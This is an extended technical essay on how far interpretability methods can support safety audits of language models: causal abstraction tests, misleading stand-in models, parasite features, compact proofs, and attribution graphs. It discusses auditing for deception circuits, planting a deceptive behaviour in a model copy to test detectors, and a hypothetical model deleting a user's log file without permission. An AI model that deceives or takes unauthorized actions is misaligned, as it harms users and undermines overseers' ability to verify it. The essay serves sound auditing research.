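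The researchers designed activation swaps for which rival accounts predict different answers. In one base text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last token from the source into the base. If these activations store a position, the model should answer "jam", which is second in the base. If the activations store the name Ann, it should answer "ale", and if they store a pointer to the source's answer, it should answer "pie".

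The position account worked at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it explained only about 20 percent of the answers, and the model relied more on the name and the pointer. In a test on a small Gemma model, the researchers scored each account by how closely its predicted probabilities matched the model's, with 1 for a perfect match. The position account scored 0.44 on average, which is worse than the 0.50 scored by treating every item on the list as equally likely. An account that combined all three strategies, with weights that depended on the place in the list, scored 0.95. The same mixture of strategies appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

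So an account that passed on short lists did worse than no account on long ones. The combined account is better but also has limits. It held up well when the researchers first added filler sentences between the items, but the balance between the strategies shifted as they added more. With 10,000 tokens of filler, position gave almost no information about the first half of the list, apart from the first item.

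A middling score can mean that an account is roughly right on every input, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and useless on the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, address this ambiguity by assigning different accounts to different inputs. Any inputs left over get a trivial account, in which the input leads directly to the output. The trivial account passes every swap because it doesn't specify any steps in between. The researchers call the share of inputs with a non-trivial account the *strength* of the explanation, and they found that strength usually has to fall as the required accuracy rises.

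Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, on logic problems with 64 possible inputs. In one comparison, no single account covered more than half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while a combination of accounts covered 75 percent. Another combination reached 88 percent. When the researchers required only 80 percent accuracy, each single account could cover all the inputs, so the combinations had no advantage. An auditor who accepted 80 percent accuracy would have found one algorithm that covered every input and had no reason to look for another.

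It is more useful to know which inputs an account holds for. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a method for diagnosing faulty accounts. The method links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then searches for a large group in which at least 98 percent of the possible links exist.

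In one test, GPT-2 small had learned to compute "(A and B) or D". Some directions in the seventh of its 12 layers seemed to represent the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. But this account held almost perfectly on inputs where "A and B" was false, which makes the answer the same as D, because the directions represented only D. This repeats the chemistry-only mistake, but here the method exposed it and identified the missing variable, "A and B". Repeating the procedure on that variable revealed the next missing piece.

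A list of exceptions drawn up afterwards helps predict behaviour on a new input only if someone can tell whether that input is an exception. Li and colleagues therefore train a classifier to sort unseen inputs by whether the account works for them. In the logic task, classifiers based on either SAE features or the truth values of A, B and D could do this. For an audit, the classifier matters as much as the account because it can flag a new input outside the range where the account was tested. It could still misclassify an input unlike any in its training data.

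### Comparing accounts across networks

Verifying even a short account takes a lot of work, and developers keep replacing their models, so it would help to know whether an account of one model also holds for the next. Comparing circuits part by part could wrongly suggest that it doesn't, as with the networks that learned modular addition.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without having to state it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the behaviour, then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its original than to those of the other network. If they are no more similar, the networks probably share an algorithm. The resulting score, *congruity*, runs from 0 to 1.

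The researchers tested the score on known answers by building transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of the designs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting, and the researchers made 100 variants of each design. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The score was also high for variants of the same design, so researchers can use it to identify both a specific algorithm and its broader family.

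Sun and Toneva then applied it to the names task in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.13 between models from different families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. They conclude that, for this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia model is enough to understand the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

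The method saves less work than this suggests, because making the variants requires knowing which parts of each model don't matter. For the names task, other researchers had already located the circuits in both families. Two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and nobody is sure why. Models that match on one task may also differ on another. Two models could share an algorithm for names while only one of them has a neuron that responds to chemistry tests. An auditor who wanted to reuse "wrong if T and C" on a new model would still have to find T in that model and swap it, using some base questions that are not about chemistry.

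## How does the wrong level of detail make a safety claim uncheckable or false?

A safety claim can be uncheckable or false whether it rests on a detailed description of the model or a simple one.

| Grain | Uncheckable | False |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | "No combination of these billions of weights leads to sabotage", when there are too many combinations to test | "The model has no deception circuit", when only a stand-in for the model lacks one |
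| Coarse | "The model is aligned", when its defenders can explain away any result | "It fails tests in every subject", when the auditor tried only chemistry |

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It had 18 connections, so there were 262,144 possible circuits, each keeping a different subset of the connections. They ran each circuit as a network of its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, which gives 45,543 explanations of this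 one network, most of them incompatible with one another.

Starting from an algorithm didn't narrow the explanation to one. The researchers wrote down two algorithms for computing XOR and searched the network for each one's variables using interchange interventions, which swap in activations from a different input. Both algorithms passed every swap, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

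The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. The true figures for the circuit search are higher, because the researchers had to skip circuits that kept 70 percent or more of the network. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, which is mildly encouraging for language models. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

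Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, so it need not be unique. For XOR, this reply holds for outputs, because there are only four inputs and every explanation gives the same output for each.

A language model has no such complete list of inputs, so two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on inputs the model receives later. We can't rely on simplicity to choose between them either, because it did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

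### Matching any algorithm to any network

Part of the problem is the map between the network and the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that computes whether two pairs of inputs are both matched or both mismatched. It stores whether the first pair matches, then stores the final answer, without separately computing whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when the two stored values are equal. A map that compares these values will therefore appear to find the missing variable, and the circuit will agree under every intervention with an algorithm that checks each pair separately. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, such agreement does not establish where in the network a variable is represented.

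Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complex as one likes, almost any network matches any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
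- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, the map can perform nearly all of the algorithm's computation itself. Each input produces unique activations, so the map can identify the input from them and look up the value that the algorithm would give each variable. After a swap, the map can set the activations to ones that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires.

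Unlike the proof, the experiments included networks that could not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the names task, in which a model has to supply the right one of two names. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained. On the task of comparing two pairs, a flexible map scored over 80 percent on an untrained network.

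In practice, one algorithm stayed at about 50 percent with every map, which the researchers attribute to their flexible map being too small. A second limit is more useful to an auditor. The map for the names task failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data. It had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the failure.

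The usual reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Geiger and colleagues connect this to an older problem in philosophy, that if any mapping counts, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They argue that which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. The failure on new names supports this, since a map that works only for familiar names is little help in predicting what the model will do with others.

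However, restricting the map to linear functions is not enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" and has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose that the verb is plural when the value along this direction, the number signal, is above zero, and that the signal is −0.5 after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". An auditor takes the direction halfway between the gender neuron and the number direction, and copies its value from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence. Because the gender neuron differs by 2 between the sentences, this raises both the neuron and the number signal by 1. The number signal is then 0.5, so the model writes "are". The auditor might conclude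 that the subject's gender controls the verb, although the gender neuron affects nothing.

Running the sentences without a swap would expose this mistake, because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". A similar mistake in the toy chemistry model is harder to catch. Suppose every test the auditor tries opens with "Exam question" and an idle neuron records those words. A linear map can read the idle neuron and write to the test feature. The account "wrong if it is about chemistry and opens with those words" then passes all 16 swaps and fits every answer the model gives without a swap. Only a test that opens differently would refute it.

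These features occur in trained models as well as in thought experiments. Sutter and colleagues found them on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Three accounts of the same networks

Careful researchers can also produce an incomplete explanation without a flexible map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe contradictory explanations of small networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 possible rearrangements. Given a pair of rearrangements, the network must output the single one that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 pairs, so researchers can test them all, and recent work such as *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses the task.

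Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer that corresponds to the product. Three results seemed to support this account strongly. Two patterns it predicted explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's 120 output scores. Removing the main product term from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. Replacing neurons with the matrix entries they were supposed to compute lowered the loss by 70 percent.

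Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of tracking whether a rearrangement is even or odd. In their account, neurons respond to sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as all those that put object 5 first. A neuron's two inputs cancel out when the answer belongs to its coset, and enough of these neurons together identify the answer. Most of the earlier evidence also fits this account. For instance, the number of cosets that two rearrangements share correlates with the matrix account's predictions.

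Stander and colleagues also tested their account with interventions. Each neuron normally turns negative values into zero. When the researchers made the neurons return absolute values instead, the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 percent, as the coset account predicts.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then identified structure that both teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors, much as the rearrangements shuffle the five objects. This explains both why the neurons resemble matrix entries and why they respond to cosets. It also solves the first study's puzzle of why networks learned one family of four-by-four matrices more often than another of the same size. The more common family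 needs at least 25 neurons for a complete circuit, and the rarer one needs 100.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a minimum accuracy from the network's weights. The coset account guaranteed 0 percent for all 100 networks they trained, because it didn't specify enough, such as how large a neuron's inputs are when they don't cancel. The new account guaranteed 50.4 percent on average, with nearly 100 percent for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. Many of those others don't work as the new account describes, so it is incomplete too. An account can still be true if its guarantee is zero, because the proof may rest on overly pessimistic assumptions.

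Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions from the coset study on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction as before. A successful intervention may therefore be weak evidence for an explanation, because other mechanisms would give the same result, though a failed one can be strong evidence against it. These teams also had advantages that an auditor of a language model lacks: a complete list of inputs, networks with about a hundred neurons, and a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly.

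### Parts that belong to a stand-in

A detailed description can be false because it describes a different network. Auditors often study a more readable network trained to imitate the original, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Even if this network reproduces the original's activations exactly, it can compute them differently.

In the toy model, an SAE could reconstruct all four rows of the table with three features: "everyday chemistry", "a test in another subject" and "a chemistry test". The SAE's training would favour this list over the true one because, on a chemistry test, the single "chemistry test" feature adds 1.41λ to the penalty for using features, while separate chemistry and test features would add 2λ. An auditor who trusted the list would attribute the errors to the chemistry-test feature and treat the feature for tests in other subjects as harmless. But adding the latter feature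 to an everyday chemistry question makes the model err, because it has the same direction as the model's test feature.

Reconstruction compares snapshots of the activations, but different computations can produce the same snapshots, so a match does not show how the network gets from one to the next. Barez and colleagues add that two networks can produce the same outputs with different algorithms, so a stand-in may contain extra circuits or be missing some of the original's.

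The original may therefore contain a deception circuit even if the stand-in does not. An auditor can test a suspicious circuit found in the stand-in by intervening on the matching part of the original and seeing whether its behaviour changes, but if they find no such circuit, they have no part to test. For example, the rule "wrong if T and C" is a stand-in for the toy model. It contains no route from everyday chemistry to an error, but the very dense chemistry question causes one in the toy model.

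Barez and colleagues suggest treating the stand-in as a high-level causal model and comparing it with the original through interchange interventions. An SAE has an advantage in this test because its directions are already fixed, so nobody can adjust them to make the interventions succeed. Barez and colleagues also hope for a theory that bounds how far the two computations can differ when the reconstruction error is small. The three-feature list can have zero reconstruction error, which suggests that such a theory would need further assumptions.

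### A claim that nothing counts against

Suppose a developer says that a model is aligned, and the model then deletes a log file that its user wanted to keep. The developer could reply, perhaps correctly, that the instruction was ambiguous, the model was confused, or the test was unrealistic. But if the developer would have such a reply to every possible result, no result could count against the claim.

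Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is *hard to vary*. They score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed data, minus a measure of its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if small edits cannot improve its score. Each change made only to explain away a failed prediction adds complexity, and an explanation that can easily be changed in this way probably didn't predict much.

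Favourable results also do little to support a vague claim. Suppose that "the model is aligned" implies nothing about the 16 swaps in the toy model, so that a right and a wrong answer are equally likely in each. The observed results then have a probability of 1 in 65,536 under that claim. Under the account "wrong if T and C", their probability is close to 1, and a single contrary result would have been strong evidence against it. The evidence therefore favours the specific account by a factor of about 65,000, even though no swap contradicts the vague claim.

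A developer could replace the vague claim with a narrower, checkable one, such as "In coding sessions like these, the model deletes files without permission less than once in 1,000 sessions." About 3,000 independent sessions without an unauthorized deletion would support this claim at the 95 percent confidence level, and frequent unauthorized deletions would refute it. The narrower claim doesn't cover the model's motives.

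### Tests for each failure

An auditor can often tell in advance that a claim has too many parts to test by estimating how many tests it would need and how long they would take. If the tests are feasible, the auditor should also look for rival explanations that fit equally well, then find an input or an intervention for which they predict different results. The absolute-value experiment was such a test for the matrix and coset accounts.

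To catch a map that does the network's work, the auditor can apply the same method to networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. If k out of B randomised networks score at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 99 randomised networks, p is 0.01 if none of them matches the real network's score. If all 99 reach 100 percent, as the untrained Pythia models did with the flexible map, p is 1 and the score provides no evidence about what the real network learned.

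This test might miss a parasite feature, since a random network is unlikely to have a direction that controls verbs in a useful way. The auditor should therefore also change only the part of the direction that distinguishes the inputs. In the example with "man" and "woman", changing only the gender neuron does not affect the verb.

If a coarse account may fit only the tested inputs, the auditor should hold back whole categories of input, such as unfamiliar names, other subjects or tests with different openings. A random sample of the same kinds of input would have missed the failure on new names.

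An auditor who uses a stand-in can train a known deceptive behaviour into a copy of the original model, build a stand-in for that copy by the same method, and check whether the circuit for the behaviour shows up. If it does not, finding no deceptive circuit in the original's stand-in is only weak evidence that the original has none. If it does, the method can detect at least one such circuit, although one that arose naturally might look different.

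Before anyone tests a model against a claim like "the model is aligned," the claim's defenders should write down which results would make them withdraw it. If they cannot name any, an auditor has nothing to check in the claim as worded.

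## How large can an explanation be and still be checked by people?

One person spending a minute on each of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would need about 283 working years of 2,000 hours. Leaving out the dead features reduces this to about 100 years. The 3.3 million neuron units that Cammarata counted in Qwen3-32B would take 27.5 years, so a hundred people could get through them in a little over three months. That would be expensive but possible. The readers would then have a label for every part, but they would not have looked at any of the connections between parts.

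People can therefore check a detailed explanation only if someone shortens it a great deal or machines do most of the reading. Shortening loses information, and the clearest measurements of this loss come from very small models, where researchers can prove what remains.

### Proofs that use an explanation

A good explanation should reduce the work of checking a claim about the model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures this. It uses explanations to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy, then compares the length of each proof with the accuracy it guarantees.

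The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of K numbers, a task called Max-of-K. Each model had one attention head and no MLP layers. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63. That gives only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists, so the researchers could run the models on every one. The models were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

The models find the largest number in a list in a simple way. The attention head copies the numbers it attends to into the output, and it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 40 gets nearly 12 times as much as 38. The order of the list hardly matters, and a direct path around the head adds little.

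Each proof consists of a program and an argument. The program calculates a number from the model's weights, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. People have to check the argument only once, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The explanation guides the design of the program. Wu and colleagues, who used this method to compare the accounts of the rearrangement networks, require the guarantee to hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee.

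| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and bound each part of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Do the same without a trick for combining the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group small numbers, and use a crude bound for a simplified direct path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

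Running the model on every list requires no understanding of how it works. The proof with 34 million operations uses the fact that the head averages what it attends to, so a model that is right on certain simple lists must also be right on mixtures of them. For the list 10, 25, 40, 12, the simple lists are those that end in 12, have 40 as their largest number and contain at most one other number, either 10 or 25. If the model gets all of those right, it also gets the original right. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, ways to choose the three numbers, and the proof assumes the least favourable order for each. This proof is about four million times shorter than one that runs every list, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

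A much shorter proof can't check every set of three numbers separately. It can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group, and count the model as wrong on the whole group if it might be wrong on any member. It can also add up the worst cases for each part of the model, even if they could never occur together. This makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee to 70 percent.

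The trick in the table tightens the bound we get from adding separate minimums. Suppose two parts of a model contribute 0 and 10 to a score on some lists, and 10 and 0 on the others. The score is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. If the researcher first moves the predictable portion of the second part's contribution into the first, the minimums become 10 and 0, and the bound is exact. The researcher has to understand the model to know which portion is predictable. Similarly, a better bound for the simplified direct path raises the guarantee from almost nothing to 63 percent.

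Gross and colleagues also compared the guarantees that proofs of the same length gave for different models. The guarantee tended to be higher for models that better fit the explanation's assumption that attention depends only on the size of the numbers. This is good evidence that the method measures an explanation's faithfulness as well as its length.

Even 95.3 percent is not very reassuring for a safety claim. It leaves about 790,000 lists without a guarantee, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong. The proof does not rule out that one of the 790,000 could trigger something harmful.

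### Small errors and worthless bounds

The shortest proofs had a problem that probably matters more for large models. A model's attention pattern comes from multiplying several weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified the product of these matrices, the error was small. They then tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each error was again small, but a proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way unless the explanation rules this out. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

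A made-up network shows how quickly a proof's limit on error can become too loose to be useful. Suppose each layer doubles errors in one of 1,000 directions and leaves errors in the others unchanged. If the doubled direction varies at random from layer to layer, a typical error grows by about 3 percent over 20 layers. Without information about how the directions line up, a proof has to allow for doubling at every layer, which multiplies the error by about a million. The proof could then only show that an initial error of 0.001 stays below about 1,000, which is far more than the usual difference in score between a right answer and a wrong one.

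Multiplying out the matrices would settle the matter, but it requires the operations that the shorter proof was meant to save. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. They suggest looking for guarantees about the typical case rather than the worst case. That seems reasonable for noise, but an auditor who suspects a hidden mechanism has less reason to accept such a guarantee, because a mechanism shaped by training may not behave like noise.

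Later work has extended the method to other small networks. The Max-of-K models had no MLP layers, which are harder to simplify because they are not linear. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied an MLP layer of 512 neurons in a transformer that adds hours on a 59-hour clock. Earlier researchers had checked what this layer does by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that it calculates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron.

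The error of such a sum depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is, so the proof can bound the error from the neurons' weights without running the model on all 3,481 pairs of hours. This explains a part of the model that others had treated as a black box. However, the standard of success was modest, since any bound that kept the relative error below 100 percent counted as informative. The bound also covers the layer's output rather than the model's accuracy.

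Wu and colleagues' proof ran only three times as fast as trying every input. Nobody could try every input to a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A proof about such a model would have to be short, so it would need a far more complete explanation than any researchers have.

### What shrinking a real explanation costs

Anthropic's circuit tracing is the best-known attempt to produce readable explanations of production models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLP neurons with a set of learned features. These resemble SAE features, but they imitate what the MLP layers compute instead of reconstructing the activations at one place in the model. The set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

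The researchers then pick one token the model wrote and draw an *attribution graph* for it. Its nodes include the features that were active, and its edges show how much each node contributed to the next. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the nodes that had little influence on the output. The table shows four versions of one graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym. The middle column gives the number of pairs of nodes, which is an upper limit on the connections someone might have to read.

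| Nodes kept | Pairs of nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 236 | 27,730 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 9,316 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 1,485 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 351 | 0.58 |

*Completeness* measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from pruned features or errors in the replacement. The default setting keeps 55 nodes. The 27-node version would fit on a page, but by this measure it omits more than 40 percent of what drives the answer.

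The method also loses information in ways other than pruning. The replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easy ones. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so when Haiku answers "(B)" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the answer came from option B, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

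The result was worse for a garbled request for malware, because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. Error nodes have no interpretation, so the researchers could not trace the source of the model's refusal. An audit for misuse would have to deal with many prompts like this.

People then simplify the pruned graph further by grouping related features by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the resulting diagrams are subjective and lose even more information. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successes. They confirmed these by changing features in the original model, so the cases are good evidence that particular mechanisms exist.

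According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each token took three hours to explain, a 1,000-token answer would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. In practice, an auditor would explain only a few important tokens. Those explanations could support a claim about why the model gave that answer, but they would provide little evidence about its other answers.

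Errors compound here too. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, the replacement model predicted the effect on the next layer fairly well, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the predicted and actual effects point in the same direction. Its predictions were much worse many layers later.

Researchers can instead train a model to have short explanations from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

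One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In it, one neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. Arora and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement needed about 200 neurons, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

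Another circuit, with only 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the model should predict too few closing brackets for a long nested list. Gao and colleagues tested the whole model, without pruning, and it did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An auditor would want an explanation like this one, which is small enough to draw and predicts a failure on inputs outside the original task.

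Even at this scale, Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. The bracket circuit's channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217, so the four edges explain one task but not everything those parts do. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect to explain a leading model fully this way.

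Their more practical proposal is to train a sparse model that imitates an ordinary one on a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. An auditor would then have to show that the sparse model computes its answers the same way the original does.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the same approach to single weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but far fewer can in an ordinary model. Explanations can therefore be readable even at the level of single weights, if developers are willing to accept the trade-offs of building a sparse model.

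### Measuring size in bits

Counting nodes is a crude way to compare explanations, since one node can stand for something very complicated. *Minimum description length*, a principle Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, allows explanations to be compared in bits instead. The best explanation is the one that minimises the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to list its errors. Adding detail therefore improves an explanation only if it shortens the list of errors by more bits than the detail takes to state.

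Suppose the toy chemistry model answered 1,024 questions. It treated 256 of them as tests, and 64 of those were about chemistry. It got those 64 wrong and all the others right. An auditor wants to tell a colleague which answers were wrong, and the colleague already has C, T and the two activations for every question. Identifying one question among 1,024 takes 10 bits, and each of the four weights takes 32 bits. The lengths of the three sentences below are rough guesses.

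| Account | Bits to state it | Exceptions | Bits to list them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never wrong" | 10 | 64 | 640 | 650 |
| "Wrong if T" | 20 | 192 | 1,920 | 1,940 |
| "Wrong if T and C" | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| The four weights | 128 | 0 | 0 | 128 |

The principle selects "T and C", as proportionality did. Suppose one of the everyday chemistry questions was the very dense one, which the model also gets wrong. "T and C" then needs one exception, for a total of 40 bits, which is still much shorter than the weights. The weights become the shorter description only with ten such exceptions. Minimum description length penalises a rare unexplained failure only slightly, which is sensible for summarising data but bad for an audit. The auditor could set the penalty for a harmful exception at 100 bits, and then one such exception would be enough to make the principle select the weights. But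 someone has to choose that penalty, and it depends on the harm rather than on the model.

How large an explanation people can check also depends on what they already know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's conciseness as its length in bits given some background theory. They distinguish this from parsimony, which counts the things an explanation refers to, and from complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. "T and C" is short only because the colleague can already read T and C. Likewise, picking out one of 30 million features takes about 25 bits, so the 27 nodes of an attribution graph fit into fewer than 700 bits, but only for a reader who has the full list of features and knows what they mean.

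A short statement can also be slow to check. "Run every list" is a very short instruction, but it led to the longest proof for Max-of-K. Compact proofs measure the work of checking directly, so they are the better guide to whether an outsider could verify a claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider them promising because they take many qualities of a good explanation into account at once.

### Letting machines read

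Software can label 34 million features, so the harder problem is making the labels accurate. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. People also made numerous mistakes, even with addition, where they could later check a feature on every relevant sum. For instance, after reading examples of text, they labeled a feature as being for any sum ending in 5, which would include 7 + 8, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The researchers expected the problem to be worse for features with many fine gradations, such as those related to refusal.

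Later automated systems have done well on ordinary text, as with the neuron descriptions from Tigges and colleagues, but Goel and colleagues found that they did poorly at choosing between lookalike features. People can check a random sample of the labels. If they read 3,000, which takes 50 hours at a minute each, and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 0.1 percent. In a list of 34 million, that still allows for up to 34,000 wrong labels. Sampling can show that most labels are right, but an auditor who wants to rule out one dangerous feature also needs to know about the wrong ones.

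AI agents can take over more of the work, including grouping features and running experiments. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a system that tests how features respond to specially written prompts and groups features that respond alike. On two circuits for naming capitals, its simplified graphs had an average completeness of 0.83 but scored only 0.53 on a stricter measure that gives no partial credit for incomplete explanations. The system removes some of the manual work from circuit tracing, though two circuits are a very small test. Barez and colleagues treat automation as one of the field's main research directions and propose guardrails for it.

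How much people need to trust an agent depends on what it reports. If it claims that a feature causes some behaviour, it can provide the experiment, and a sceptic can repeat the ablation without reading the rest of the agent's work. If it reports that it found nothing, it has no such experiment to provide. The organisers of an auditing contest can score that report because they planted the flaw themselves, but nobody has a complete list of a production model's flaws to check the report against.

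People don't have to read a machine-checked proof or trust its author, because a proof checker, which is a fairly small program, tests every step. AI models made such proofs far easier to write in 2026. Machine checking suits the compact-proof method well, because an untrusted AI could propose any number of explanations and the worst outcome would be a weak guarantee. It doesn't solve the problem of compounding errors, though, because an AI won't find a short proof if there is no short reason why the errors stay small.

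People still have to read the statement that the machine proved. In the toy chemistry model, the arithmetic simplifies to h = max(0, C + T − 1). A checker could easily confirm the theorem "If C and T are each 0 or 1, the model errs only when both are 1." This theorem doesn't apply to the very dense chemistry question, where C is 2, but a regulator in a hurry might take it to mean that the model never gets chemistry wrong in everyday use. The theorem "The model errs exactly when C + T is greater than 1.5" is just as short and easy to prove, and it covers the dense question.

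Gross and colleagues could write their statement because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact meaning, though they still needed extra steps to account for how computers round real numbers. "The model never deceives a user" has no exact definition. A developer could replace it with a condition on the network, for example that a certain deception feature stays below 0.1 on every permitted input. If a machine proved that, somebody would still have to decide whether the feature covers every kind of deception that matters, which a proof checker can't determine.

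## Does a claim about what a model would do need evidence from its weights?

A claim that a deception feature stays below 0.1 on every permitted input is a claim about what the model would do, including on inputs nobody has run. No record of past activations can establish it, but the weights determine what the model would do with any text.

In the toy chemistry model, the weights were enough to predict the error on the very dense chemistry question. But they don't determine how often users will ask such a question, so a claim about how often the model will fail also needs evidence about its inputs.

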